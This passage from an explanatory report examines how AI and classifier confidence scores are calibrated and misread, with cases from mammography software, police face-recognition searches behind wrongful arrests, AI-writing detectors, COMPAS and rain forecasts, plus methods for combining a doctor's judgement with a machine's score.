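Setting *T* = 2 halves the raw scores, which lowered the plant app's 77% to 57%. The developer chooses *T* using cases held back from training, picking the value that minimises the average of −log(p), where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer. Finding this value takes a fraction of a second. Dividing the 110-layer network's raw scores by it reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Dividing all the raw scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the network gives the same answers with the same accuracy.

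Histogram binning, which is even simpler to explain, replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its group. It works for any kind of score, including a similarity score. On the same network it reduced the ECE to 2.7%. A more flexible method called matrix scaling raised the ECE to 25.5%. It has to fit about 10,000 numbers for 100 classes, and it had only 5,000 pictures to fit them to.

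Mattei and Loureiro (2026) report in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is still the most popular method. Scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, now includes it. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction linear in the raw scores that never changes a classifier's answers. They also trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test the calibration of yes-or-no predictions. Other methods have improved since 2017, and matrix scaling can now compete with temperature scaling if developers restrict the fitting carefully. The cause of overconfidence has become less clear, because calibration does not steadily worsen as models get larger in the simplified cases that theorists can analyse.

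Mattei and Loureiro warn about small test sets. If the classifier happens to get every test case right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every score into 100%. A hospital that recalibrated a program on 40 easy images could therefore make it more overconfident. One solution is to allow only corrections that lower confidence.

Temperature scaling also can't correct every kind of error. When there are two possible answers, such as disease or no disease, it moves scores towards 50% or away from it but never across it, so no temperature can correct a score of 60% for patients whose risk is 20%. Platt scaling, the older method from which Guo and colleagues derived theirs, computes 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))) from the raw score *z*. The constant *b* can move all the scores up or down, which is the correction needed when a disease becomes rarer or more common.

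### Why calibration does not travel

These methods assume that future cases will resemble the test cases, but often they don't. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the new data differed from the training data. In medicine, *Caveats in Using Abnormality/Probability Scores from Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Park and Hwang, 2024) points to differences in patient populations, in how hospitals measure things, and in medical practice over time. Park and Hwang add that these typically harm calibration more than discrimination.

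A change in the base rate shows why. Suppose a score is calibrated where the base rate is π₀, and someone uses it where the base rate is π₁. If *p* is the score, the correct odds in the new setting are

new odds = p/(1 − p) × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

Suppose half the patients in the original test had the disease, and a patient scores 90%. The odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9. In a population where 1% have the disease, the odds before the test are 1 to 99, so the same score gives odds of 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 8%.

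A score that means a 90% chance of illness when half the patients are ill means a much lower chance when only 1% are. To mean 90% in the first group, the score must be nine times as common among the ill as among the healthy. For example, 45% of ill people and 5% of healthy people might get it. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 people are ill, 45 of the 100 ill people and 495 of the 9,900 healthy people will get this score. Only 45 of these 540 people, or about 8%, are ill.

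The formula multiplies the odds for every score by the same factor, so the scores stay in the same order. Discrimination is therefore unchanged, and a study that measured only discrimination would miss the problem. Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance measures for radiologists, describes an approved program for finding blood clots in the lungs that detects 94% of clots and correctly clears 95% of scans without clots. Where 3% of patients have a clot, the program is correct on 95% of scans, but 63% of its alarms are false.

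The odds formula assumes that ill people get the same range of scores in both places, and that healthy people do too. This assumption can fail badly. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* tested mammography software on women who had already had breast cancer and later developed it in the other breast. At its usual cut-off of 10, the software missed 40% of these new cancers, and half of them scored 23.5 or less. In a South Korean screening trial with the same cut-off, software missed only 10% of cancers. Adjusting for the base rate can't correct such a difference, because the cancers themselves scored differently.

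### Mammography scores

The company whose chest X-ray program gave the 72-year-old man his 26% also sells a mammogram program, Lunit INSIGHT MMG. It gives each breast an "abnormality score" from 0% to 100% and displays anything under 10 as "low". Lee, Hong and Kim (2024) write in *Positive Predictive Values of Abnormality Scores* that doctors generally read such scores as the likelihood of cancer. To test whether that reading is correct, they followed up 656 breasts with scores of 10 or more at a South Korean hospital. About half were from screening, and the rest were from diagnostic examinations, often of women with a lump.

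| Score | Cancer, screening | Cancer, diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 5.1% (12 of 235) | 14.9% (26 of 174) |
| 50–69 | 29.0% (9 of 31) | 37.2% (16 of 43) |
| 70–89 | 57.9% (11 of 19) | 71.0% (22 of 31) |
| 90 or more | 96.3% (26 of 27) | 94.8% (91 of 96) |
| All flagged | 18.6% (58 of 312) | 45.1% (155 of 344) |

The score is informative, since the cancer rate rises from one band to the next in both columns. But anyone who read it as a probability would overestimate the risk for most women in screening. In each of the three lower bands, the cancer rate in screening is below the lowest score in the band. For scores of 50 to 69, for example, the rate was 29%. Scores of 90 or more are about right as probabilities.

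Some of these groups are too small to give precise cancer rates. Screening cases with scores of 70 to 89 had 11 cancers in 19 breasts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The difference between screening and diagnostic cases is statistically significant only in the lowest band. Lee and colleagues also chose the band boundaries to make the cancer rates differ as much as possible, so the contrast would probably be weaker in new patients.

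Their counts can be used to test the odds formula. Among all flagged breasts, the odds of cancer were 3.6 times as high in diagnostic cases as in screening. If only the base rate differed, the odds should also be 3.6 times as high within each band. For scores of 10 to 49, this predicts a diagnostic cancer rate of 16%, close to the actual 14.9%. For scores of 50 to 69, it predicts about 60%, but the actual rate was 37.2%. Chance may explain part of the error, but 22% of the healthy breasts in the diagnostic group scored 50 or more, compared with 12% in screening, so a high score was weaker evidence of cancer there.

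In an editorial accompanying this study, Park and Hwang say doctors should not read a displayed score of 77% as a 77% probability of disease, because usually nobody knows how well such scores are calibrated. A vendor may also have adjusted the program's raw output to fit a more convenient range.

They also warn against reading the score as 77% certainty in the diagnosis. A program can give a high probability even when it has too little information to be reliable. Suppose 1,000 images score 90% and 900 of them show cancer, so the score is calibrated. But 100 of the images might be of an unusual kind, and only 60 of those might show cancer, compared with 840 of the other 900. A doctor looking at one of the unusual images should not rely on the 90%. Methods for detecting such cases exist, but Park and Hwang wrote in 2024 that products did not yet include them.

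The positive predictive value was lower in a much larger group of screened women. In *Breast Cancers Detected and Missed by AI-CAD*, Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) analysed the AI-STREAM trial, in which 24,543 South Korean women had screening mammograms. The trial used a version of the same Lunit program, according to Yee in *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection*. The program gave 1,535 results of 10 or more, and 133 of these were cancers, a positive predictive value of 8.7%. This is less than half the 18.6% that Lee and colleagues found in screening. Different base rates may explain part of the gap, but Lee and colleagues don't report how common cancer was among all the women screened at their hospital.

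Chang and colleagues divided the positive results into nine groups by score, each spanning ten points. The positive predictive value rose with the score, but for women with dense breasts it was below 3% at scores in the tens and thirties. A woman who saw "35%" on her report could easily believe her risk was more than ten times its actual level.

Scales without a percent sign can mislead in the same way. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covered 99,489 screening examinations in Norway that software had rated from 1 to 10. About a tenth of them got a 10, and screening found cancer in 5.9% of these. Another 87 women with a 10 were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, which brings the total to 6.8%. About 14 in 15 women with the highest possible score therefore did not have cancer.

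*Is a score enough?* proposes showing two error rates with each score. The false discovery rate is the share of cases at or above that score that turn out to be healthy, and the false omission rate is the share below it that turn out to be ill. In the Korean hospital's screening group, 31 of the 77 breasts with scores of 50 or more had no cancer, so the display for a score of 50 would include a false discovery rate of 40%. This is much easier to interpret than the bare score, though the proposal still needs testing on users. The rates depend on the base rate, so a hospital would need figures from patients like its own. Collecting them could take years, since more than two years of mammograms at the Korean hospital included only 27 breasts in the screening group with scores of 90 or more.

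### What the radiologist already knows

Even in one hospital, the same score can correspond to very different risks depending on what else a doctor knows about the patient. Lee and colleagues had a senior radiologist record what they saw at the spot the program had marked. In 158 of the 656 breasts the radiologist saw no abnormality, and none of these had cancer. Most had low scores, but seven scored between 50 and 69. In that same range, the cancer rate was 14% when the radiologist saw only microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) and 65% when they saw a mass without microcalcifications. A doctor who sees nothing abnormal in the image therefore has good reason to think the risk is far lower than the score suggests.

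The study found no cancers in 158 cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. The radiologist reviewed the images afterwards, and the paper does not mention hiding the diagnoses. Someone who knows that a breast contained cancer is more likely to see something suspicious in it. Some breasts were classed as healthy based on a same-day ultrasound or extra images, without later follow-up, so the study may have missed a few cancers.

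Other studies show that radiologists overlook some cancers that software finds. In AI-STREAM, this was true of five of the 148 cancers. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* describes a 55-year-old woman whom two radiologists would not have called back. The software gave her a score of 73, and she had an invasive cancer that had spread to a lymph node. In that study, 19 of the 86 women recalled because of the software (22%) had cancer, compared with 9 of the 263 recalled because of a single radiologist. The 86 were a small selection from 1,886 cases that the software had flagged, so the 22% doesn't apply to its flags in general. Still, it would be dangerous to conclude that a flag is false just because the radiologist saw nothing.

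In *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, Han, Yun and colleagues (2025) studied 194 suspicious mammograms using the same Lunit program, whose score they describe as an estimated likelihood of malignancy. Radiologists had already graded each case on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images on which 4A means a cancer risk of 2 to 10%, 4B 10 to 50% and 4C 50 to 95%. Among cases with scores of 35 or more, 7 of 16 graded 4A were malignant (44%), compared with 63 of 77 graded 4B or 4C (82%). Some of this difference arises because the second group probably had higher scores within that range, but the radiologist's grade is likely to have added information beyond the score.

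Among cases with scores below 35, the cancer rate differed little by grade. Cancer was present in 10 of the 60 cases graded 4A (17%) and 8 of the 41 graded 4B or 4C (20%). Lesions that had worried the radiologist were much less likely to be cancer if they scored low, but a one-in-five risk is still far too high to ignore.

A doctor can't treat the score and the radiologist's opinion as independent evidence, because both come largely from the same image. Heckerman illustrates this problem with three news reports based on one telephone call. The doctor can safely add information the program lacks, such as a lump she can feel or earlier mammograms, which Yee reports the software in AI-STREAM did not use.

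### Comparing a score with the 2% threshold for biopsy

Doctors consider a biopsy when the risk of breast cancer is above about 2%. If an abnormality score were a probability, they could compare it directly with this threshold. Do, Jang and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography*, using 435 mammograms that showed suspicious microcalcifications. Every patient had had a biopsy, and 149 of the cases were malignant. The researchers lowered the radiologist's BI-RADS grade by one step when the Lunit score was below 2% and raised it by one step when the score was above 2%. They took the low scores from the program's database because its display shows everything below 10 as negative.

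The rule moved 27 of the 312 cases graded 4A down to category 3, for which doctors normally recommend follow-up instead of a biopsy. None of the 27 was malignant, and Do and colleagues suggest that such patients could avoid unnecessary biopsies. The result is encouraging, but 27 cases are too few to show that a score of 2% means a 2% risk. The true risk could still be about 10%, five times the threshold.

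The radiologists' own grades were not calibrated in this group either. A grade of 4A should mean a risk of 2 to 10%, but 22% of the cases with this grade were malignant (about 69 of 312). Han and colleagues found the same share in their 4A cases (17 of 76). In both studies all the patients had had tissue removed for testing, and Do and colleagues worked at a specialist hospital where cancer was more common than elsewhere. Researchers would need about 150 patients with scores below a cutoff, none with cancer, to show with 95% confidence that the risk below it is under 2%. Those patients would have to come from the population in which doctors would use the cutoff.

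## How people misread confidence scores

Even a confidence score that researchers have tested on the right patients means only one thing, and people misread it when they think it means something else. Surveys have measured some of these mistakes, but the evidence for others is a handful of cases that went badly enough to end up in court or be reported in a newspaper.

### Similarity read as identity

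On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. Almost ten months later, a deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and prosecutors dropped all charges that October. In June 2026 he sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation. Most of what follows comes from the ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), which gives only Dillon's side.

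An officer used his phone to photograph a screen showing the restaurant's video of the man. The face is turned and partly in shadow in these photos, which Dillon's lawyers believe police used for the face search. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and emailed the result to the investigating officer, who wrote in his notes that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". The lawyers allege that the sergeant did not mention how many other candidates the search had returned, what their scores were, or that the result was only a lead.

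The officer telephoned Dillon the same day. Dillon recalls telling him about a scar that runs from his hairline to his nose, and the officer replying that he was convinced. In January another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, and she wrote that she was "100%" sure the man was Dillon. Licence-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. A judge signed the warrant application. According to the complaint, it included the 93% and the manager's choice, but left out the phone call, the camera results and her statement that the suspect was a regular customer.

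A similarity score can't be the chance that two images show the same person. A search returns a list of candidates. If each is a different person, at most one can be the person in the picture, so their chances can't add up to more than 100%. But two candidates can have similarity scores of 93% and 85%, which add up to 178%.

An affidavit on police face searches, published by NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, describes a New York police system that lists 200 or more candidates per search. In a list of 200 different people, at least 199 are wrong, whatever their scores, and all 200 are wrong if the person police are looking for isn't in the database. The affidavit also cites one police department's documents, which show that someone it investigated and eventually charged had appeared at rank 319.

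In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-recognition system, to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. At the default cut-off of 80%, the software returned 28 matches, all of them false. If a score of 80% meant an 80% chance that two photographs showed the same person, at least about 22 of the matches should have been correct. The test was harsh, because presumably none of the members was in the arrest database, but police usually don't know whether a suspect is in their database.

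Lawyers make this mistake too. In 2020 Emma Lux wrote in *Facing the Future*, a law review article that advises defence lawyers on such evidence, that the software reports "the probability" that the two photographs match. She then quoted a Microsoft technical note that defines the score as a measure of similarity. According to the note, a higher score also makes it more likely that the images show the same person. This is true, and may explain why people mistake the score for a probability.

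Journalists have also misreported what the number measures. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that the software "concluded with 93 percent confidence" that the suspect was Dillon. The complaint refers to an "85% match" for Jalil Richardson, another man the Jacksonville office wrongly arrested. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* calls this "85 percent accuracy". The officer recorded the sergeant's phrase as a match "on facial features", which is fairly close to what the software measures.

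It is hard to know how much the number influenced Dillon's arrest. By Dillon's account, the officer said he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was convinced, so the resemblance may have persuaded him more than the 93% did. The score probably mattered more to the judge, who received it in writing and, if the complaint is right, was given no explanation of it.

The manager's choice depended on the same search, although it looked like separate evidence. The software picks candidates whose faces resemble the suspect's, and police then add photographs of five other people who resemble the candidate, so even an innocent candidate is likely to look more like the man the witness remembers than the other five do. Heckerman's example of three news reports based on one telephone call has the same problem.

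The operator of the face database blames the officer. Dillon's original complaint alleged that the search used FACES, a system run by the sheriff of Pinellas County, and named that sheriff as a defendant. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* quotes his office's reply that results are "never 'matches'", that officers must investigate independently, and that the error was "a people problem". Jacksonville Beach's policy also describes the results as leads. The sheriff is right that a search result can't justify an arrest by itself. But an officer who knows that a result is a lead still has to decide how strong it is, and "93%" looks like a measure of that strength.

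The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 13 July, no longer lists the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. It also no longer identifies the database as FACES, so the public can't tell which program produced the 93% or what scale it used. News outlets had reported no ruling by early October 2026.

Police can also disregard a low score. Lux reports that a 2015 search by the Jacksonville office returned Willie Lynch as a possible drug seller with only one star of confidence. An analyst still sent officers his photograph and criminal record, identifying him as the likely offender. According to Dillon's lawyers, she later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. Lynch maintained that the match was false.

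According to the complaint, 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States followed incorrect face searches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. These cases show that the error can be serious, but not how common it is. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2016 that FACES alone handled 8,000 searches a month, and Dillon's lawyers allege that the Pinellas office doesn't track what happens afterwards.

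### Reversing a conditional probability

People often know how likely an ill person, or a healthy one, is to get a high score, and wrongly use that figure alone to judge how likely someone with a high score is to be ill. They make the same mistake when a score is used to judge guilt.

In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues told 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is positive in 5% of healthy people. They then asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. If the test detects every case, testing 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer, from 27 people, was 95%. Those 27 had apparently turned "5% of healthy people test positive" into "5% of people who test positive are healthy".

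Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the study with 61 people in 2014. Fourteen answered correctly, and 27 again answered 95%. Both groups were small and answered a written puzzle about a laboratory test, so the results may not apply exactly to AI scores. Still, almost half of each medically trained group made the same error, 36 years apart.

The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence for the chance that a person who matches is innocent. At the trial of Andrew Deen in England, a forensic scientist agreed that the likelihood of a DNA sample coming from any man other than Deen was one in three million. That figure was supposed to be the chance that a randomly chosen innocent man would match. The Court of Appeal later quashed the conviction.

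The chance that an innocent person gets a high score can be very different from the chance that a high scorer is innocent, especially in face searches, where police compare one picture with millions of others. Suppose only one wrong image in a million scores 93% or more. A prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury that an innocent man had a one-in-a-million chance of such a score. But the FACES database held over 38.5 million images in 2022, so about 38 images of innocent people would score that high. If the offender's image does too, each image shows a different person, and police have no other evidence, a person picked from this group has only about a 1 in 39 chance of being the offender.

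Teachers can misread the error rate of software that detects AI-written essays. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, claimed in 2023 that the software wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents. A teacher might take this to mean that a flagged student has less than a 1% chance of being innocent. Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, of which 200 contain AI text. If the detector flags 170 of those and 1% of the other 9,800, then 98 of its 268 flags are false, which is more than a third. When Vanderbilt University switched the detector off in 2023, it estimated that, at a 1% error rate, the software would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers its students had submitted the year before.

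### A share read as a chance

Turnitin's detector also displays a percentage for each essay. According to the company's guide, this is the share of the essay's ordinary prose that the software classifies as AI-written. In an essay of 50 sentences of similar length, a result of 40% means the software flagged about 20 of them. A teacher could easily misread the result as a 40% chance that the student cheated.

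The share of an essay that software labels as AI-written can be higher or lower than the chance that the student used AI. One student might paste a chatbot's paragraph into an otherwise original essay and get a score of 20%, although she almost certainly used AI. Another might write the whole essay himself in stiff, formulaic English and get 100%. Some detectors do make this kind of error. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors, not including Turnitin's, on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of the essays as AI-written.

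Even proof that a student used AI would not prove cheating, because some teachers allow it. Turnitin warns against punishing students based on its AI-detection percentage alone. Since 2024, it has also replaced results from 1% to 19% with an asterisk, because false alarms are more common in that range. This helps with false alarms, but teachers are still just as likely to misread a score of 40%.

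The evidence for this misreading in schools is anecdotal, and how many teachers make it is unknown. But Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported in 2020 that some participants in experiments on American election forecasts confused a candidate's chance of winning with her expected share of the vote. A candidate who expects 52% of the vote may have an 80% chance of winning. Readers who take the 52% as her chance may think the race is about even, and those who take the 80% as her share may expect a landslide.

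### A rank read as a risk

A COMPAS score shows where a defendant ranks, from 1 to 10, in a reference group. Someone who reads a 7 as a 70% chance of reoffending is mistaking a rank for a probability. Each score covers a tenth of the reference group, so if a 1 meant a 10% chance, a 2 meant 20%, and so on up to 100% for a 10, the average risk in the group would be 55%. This reading can therefore be right for every score only if 55% of the group reoffend.

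In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. A later analysis of the same data by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that about 60% of defendants with a 7 for general reoffending were charged with a new crime, which is not far below 70%. The gap was far larger for violent crime, which is scored on the same 1-to-10 scale. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people the program had predicted would commit a violent crime did so. Violent crime is rarer, so the same rank corresponds to a much smaller risk.

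One of ProPublica's cases shows how a judge may react to such a rating. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and Zilly's lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in county jail. COMPAS rated him a high risk for violent crime. The judge said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be" and gave him two years in prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that without COMPAS.

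The judge's remark doesn't show what probability he had in mind. But if the Florida figures are any guide, most people rated high risk for violence don't commit a violent crime in the next two years. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required reports that include COMPAS scores to carry a warning to judges that the scores come from group data and that nobody had yet validated them on Wisconsin's population. We don't know how many judges read the ranks as probabilities, and the evidence consists of individual cases like Zilly's.

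### A correct probability for the wrong event

A number can be a real, well-calibrated probability and still mislead people who are wrong about what it is a probability of. In 2005 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues published a survey of pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. They asked what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means and offered three answers:

- it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region
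- it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time
- it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow

"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow" (Gigerenzer et al., 2005) reports a survey in New York and four European cities that asked people whether such a forecast means rain for 30% of the time, over 30% of the area, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third. A majority chose it only in New York. People in all four European cities judged it the least appropriate, and their most popular answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time.

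People can read a 30% chance of rain in two ways, and the difference matters to someone planning an outdoor wedding. If the forecast means it will rain for 30% of the day, rain is certain and she should hire a tent. If it means it rains on 30% of such days, she will probably not need one. The confusion is about what the 30% refers to, so training people in arithmetic or improving the forecast's calibration would not fix it.

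New Yorkers may have done better because American forecasts had included such percentages since the 1960s, but experience doesn't seem to be enough. In 2008, Rebecca Morss and colleagues reported that only about a fifth of a national American sample chose the meteorologists' meaning when asked a similar question with more answers to choose from.

Gigerenzer argues that people misread "a 30% chance" because it does not specify the class of events it refers to, so they supply their own. In his example, a psychiatrist told patients that they had a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. Some thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters. When he began saying instead that three to five of every ten patients he treated had such a problem, his patients became less anxious. Zhang and colleagues also specified the class in their income predictions,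 by stating how often the machine was right about similar people.

It is just as unclear what event many AI scores refer to, including the 26% beside the 72-year-old man's lung nodule. No survey as large as the rain study has shown what doctors think such a number means.

A face search may correctly identify the person in a photograph who is nevertheless not the person the police are looking for. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes how Jacksonville deputies arrested a supermarket assistant manager for trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. The "girl" was an undercover officer. Someone had sent the officer photographs of a man, and a face search correctly identified him as the assistant manager. But Biometric Update reports that the sender had taken the pictures from the assistant manager's Facebook page. Even a perfectly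 calibrated score of 99.9% would have applied only to who was in the photographs, and the police needed to know who had sent them. The man spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his children and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees before prosecutors dropped the charges.

### A high number read as certainty

Some people understand what a score refers to but ignore the remaining chance of error. If a program's 95% scores are accurate, a clinic that acts on 40 such results a day will act on about two wrong ones. A user who receives 14 independent pieces of advice at 95% is more likely than not to get at least one that is wrong, since the chance that all 14 are right is 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49%.

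Dillon's lawyers allege that the officer treated the 93% as a "near-certain identification". The more serious mistake was to treat the number as a probability at all. If it had been one, his decision would have been much easier to defend, because American law doesn't require police to be 93% sure before they ask for an arrest warrant. He would still have had a reason to keep investigating, since seven in every 100 people arrested on such evidence would be innocent.

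Evidence is mixed on whether people generally round high probabilities up to certainty. In the election experiments by Westwood and colleagues, people who saw a candidate's chance of winning were more certain of the result than those who saw her expected vote share. Gambling experiments provide evidence against such rounding. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a hypothetical choice between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000, four in five took the sure amount, although the gamble was worth more on average. These people did not treat 80% as certain. People may be more careful when the question makes them think about losing than when they just see a high number beside an answer.

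### What people say when asked about AI scores

Few studies have asked people directly what an AI's confidence means to them. In 2023 Snehal Prabhudesai and colleagues had 17 people without mathematical training think aloud while they used decision-support programs, with and without information about how uncertain each prediction was. The uncertainty information made them slow down, think more analytically, and become less inclined to rely too much on the program. This suggests that ordinary users don't simply ignore such information. But a study of 17 people can only show how some users reason, not how many of the wider public would make a given mistake.

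Larger experiments usually measure whether people follow advice more often when its score is high, which most people could do without knowing what the score means. People may prefer a similarity score of 93% to one of 60% whether or not they mistake the scores for probabilities. The misreading shows only when the user has to compare the score with something outside the program, such as a 2% threshold for biopsy or the strength of a man's alibi.

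Experts' statements about how users read scores are weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues' remark about how doctors read mammography scores is plausible, but their study examined the scores, not the doctors. The rain survey's method would be a better test. Researchers could show radiologists a score of 35%, or police officers a "93% match", and ask them to choose between several specific meanings. They could also ask how many of 100 patients with that score would have cancer, or how many of 100 such matches would be the right man, and compare the answers with the true figures.

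## How people combine the machine's confidence with their own judgement

A user who knows what a score means still has to decide how far it should change their own opinion. Probability theory has a precise rule for combining two opinions that rest on separate evidence. But a doctor and a program reading the same X-ray share their evidence, and few people could do the arithmetic in their heads even if the rule applied.

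### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. A person is 70% sure of A, and a machine gives B a probability of 80%. Both are calibrated and their evidence is independent, which means that among cases with the same right answer, knowing the person's opinion doesn't help predict the machine's. The machine's odds for B are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the person's are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Multiplying them gives odds of 1.71, or a probability of 63%. The person should switch to B, but with much less confidence than the machine's 80%. If the person had also favoured B, at 70%, the combined odds would have been 4 × 2.33 = 9.3, or a probability of 90%.

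In general, if the person gives B a probability *h*, the machine gives it *m*, and the base rate of B is π, then

combined odds = [h/(1 − h)] × [m/(1 − m)] / [π/(1 − π)]

The division is necessary because both opinions already include the base rate, so multiplying them counts it twice. When A and B start out equally likely, the last term is 1 and drops out, but for a rare disease it matters a great deal. If 1% of patients have the disease, and a doctor and a machine independently put one patient's risk at 10%, the combined risk is 55%, whereas averaging the two figures would give 10%. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, so the two opinions together multiply them by 121.

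When the two answers start out equally likely, this rule always chooses the surer party's answer. That failed for the 35 patients in the earlier example because the doctor's and the machine's estimates were not independent.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose half the patients at a clinic are ill, and a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones. A doctor's estimate and a machine's score are both based only on the shadow, so for a patient who has it, both correctly put the risk at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the doctor treats the score as independent evidence and multiplies the two odds, she gets 16 to 1, or 94%. But the risk is still 80%, because both estimates use the same evidence. If she diagnoses every patient with the shadow as ill, she will be wrong about 20 in 100 of them, rather than the six or so she expects.

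Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that radiologists failed to allow for the overlap between their own information and the machine's. The mistake is easy to make. A doctor looks again at a spot the machine has marked, sees why it might be suspicious, and takes her new impression as confirmation.

Usually the person's evidence and the machine's overlap only in part. A rough correction is to raise the person's odds to a power between 0, for complete overlap, and 1, for none, before multiplying them by the machine's odds. If the person gives B a 70% chance and the machine gives it 80%, a power of 0.5 makes the combined chance 86% instead of 90%. Nobody can tell the right power from the screen, because it depends on how often the person and the machine make the same mistakes. Where researchers have counted outcomes for each combination of judgements, as with the 158 mammograms in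 which a radiologist saw nothing abnormal, those counts are a better guide than a formula.

### When a higher score should count against the advice

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that illness need not become more likely as either the doctor or the machine grows more confident of it, contrary to what most people would assume. This can happen even when the machine is perfectly calibrated. The table shows an example from their proof, with numbers added. It gives the number of patients who are ill in each of six groups of ten, and the empty cells are combinations that never occur.

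| Doctor's suspicion | Machine shows 40% | Machine shows 50% | Machine shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 10 | | |
| Medium | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | |
| High | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Taken separately, the doctor and the machine both look sensible. The machine is calibrated, since 12 of the 30 patients with a score of 40% are ill, as are 10 of the 20 with 50% and 8 of the 10 with 80%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative because 20% of patients are ill when it is low, 50% when it is medium and 60% when it is high.

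If a missed illness and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, the doctor should treat only the three groups in which eight of ten are ill, which is the right decision for 48 of the 60 patients. But this means treating patients she strongly suspects when the machine shows 40% and not treating them when it shows 50%. No doctor who takes a higher score as a reason to treat would do that. If she takes both stronger suspicion and a higher score as reasons to treat, her best rule is to treat everyone she strongly suspects, plus the medium group at 50%. That rule is right for only 42 patients.

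This pattern could arise if the 50% scores included harmless scars that alarm the doctor, while the 40% scores included faint tumours in patients with a lump she can feel. The machine's scores are correct on average across all patients, but not across those about whom she has a particular opinion. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that the example is artificial, but a single reversal of this kind is enough to rule out the best decisions.

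Their condition for avoiding the problem is alignment. Let *h* and *h′* be two levels of the person's confidence that a patient is ill, and *b* and *b′* two machine scores. The two parties are aligned if, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

P(ill | h, b) ≤ P(ill | h′, b′)

Alignment means that if both parties are at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, illness is at least as common in the first group. The bottom row of the table breaks this condition, because the share of patients who are ill falls from 80% to 20% as the score rises from 40% to 50%. When alignment holds, one of the best possible rules always treats higher confidence as a stronger reason to act. If there are violations but none is larger than two percentage points, some rule of this kind still comes within five percentage points of the best possible accuracy.

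A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the machine separately for each level of the person's confidence, a method known as multicalibration. The doctor would first record how strongly she suspects illness, and the machine would then show how often patients who had the same original score and raised the same level of suspicion turn out to be ill. For patients she strongly suspects, the three scores would become 80%, 20% and 80%. She should act on these new scores directly because they already include her suspicion, and weighing it again would count it twice.

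### Experiments on alignment

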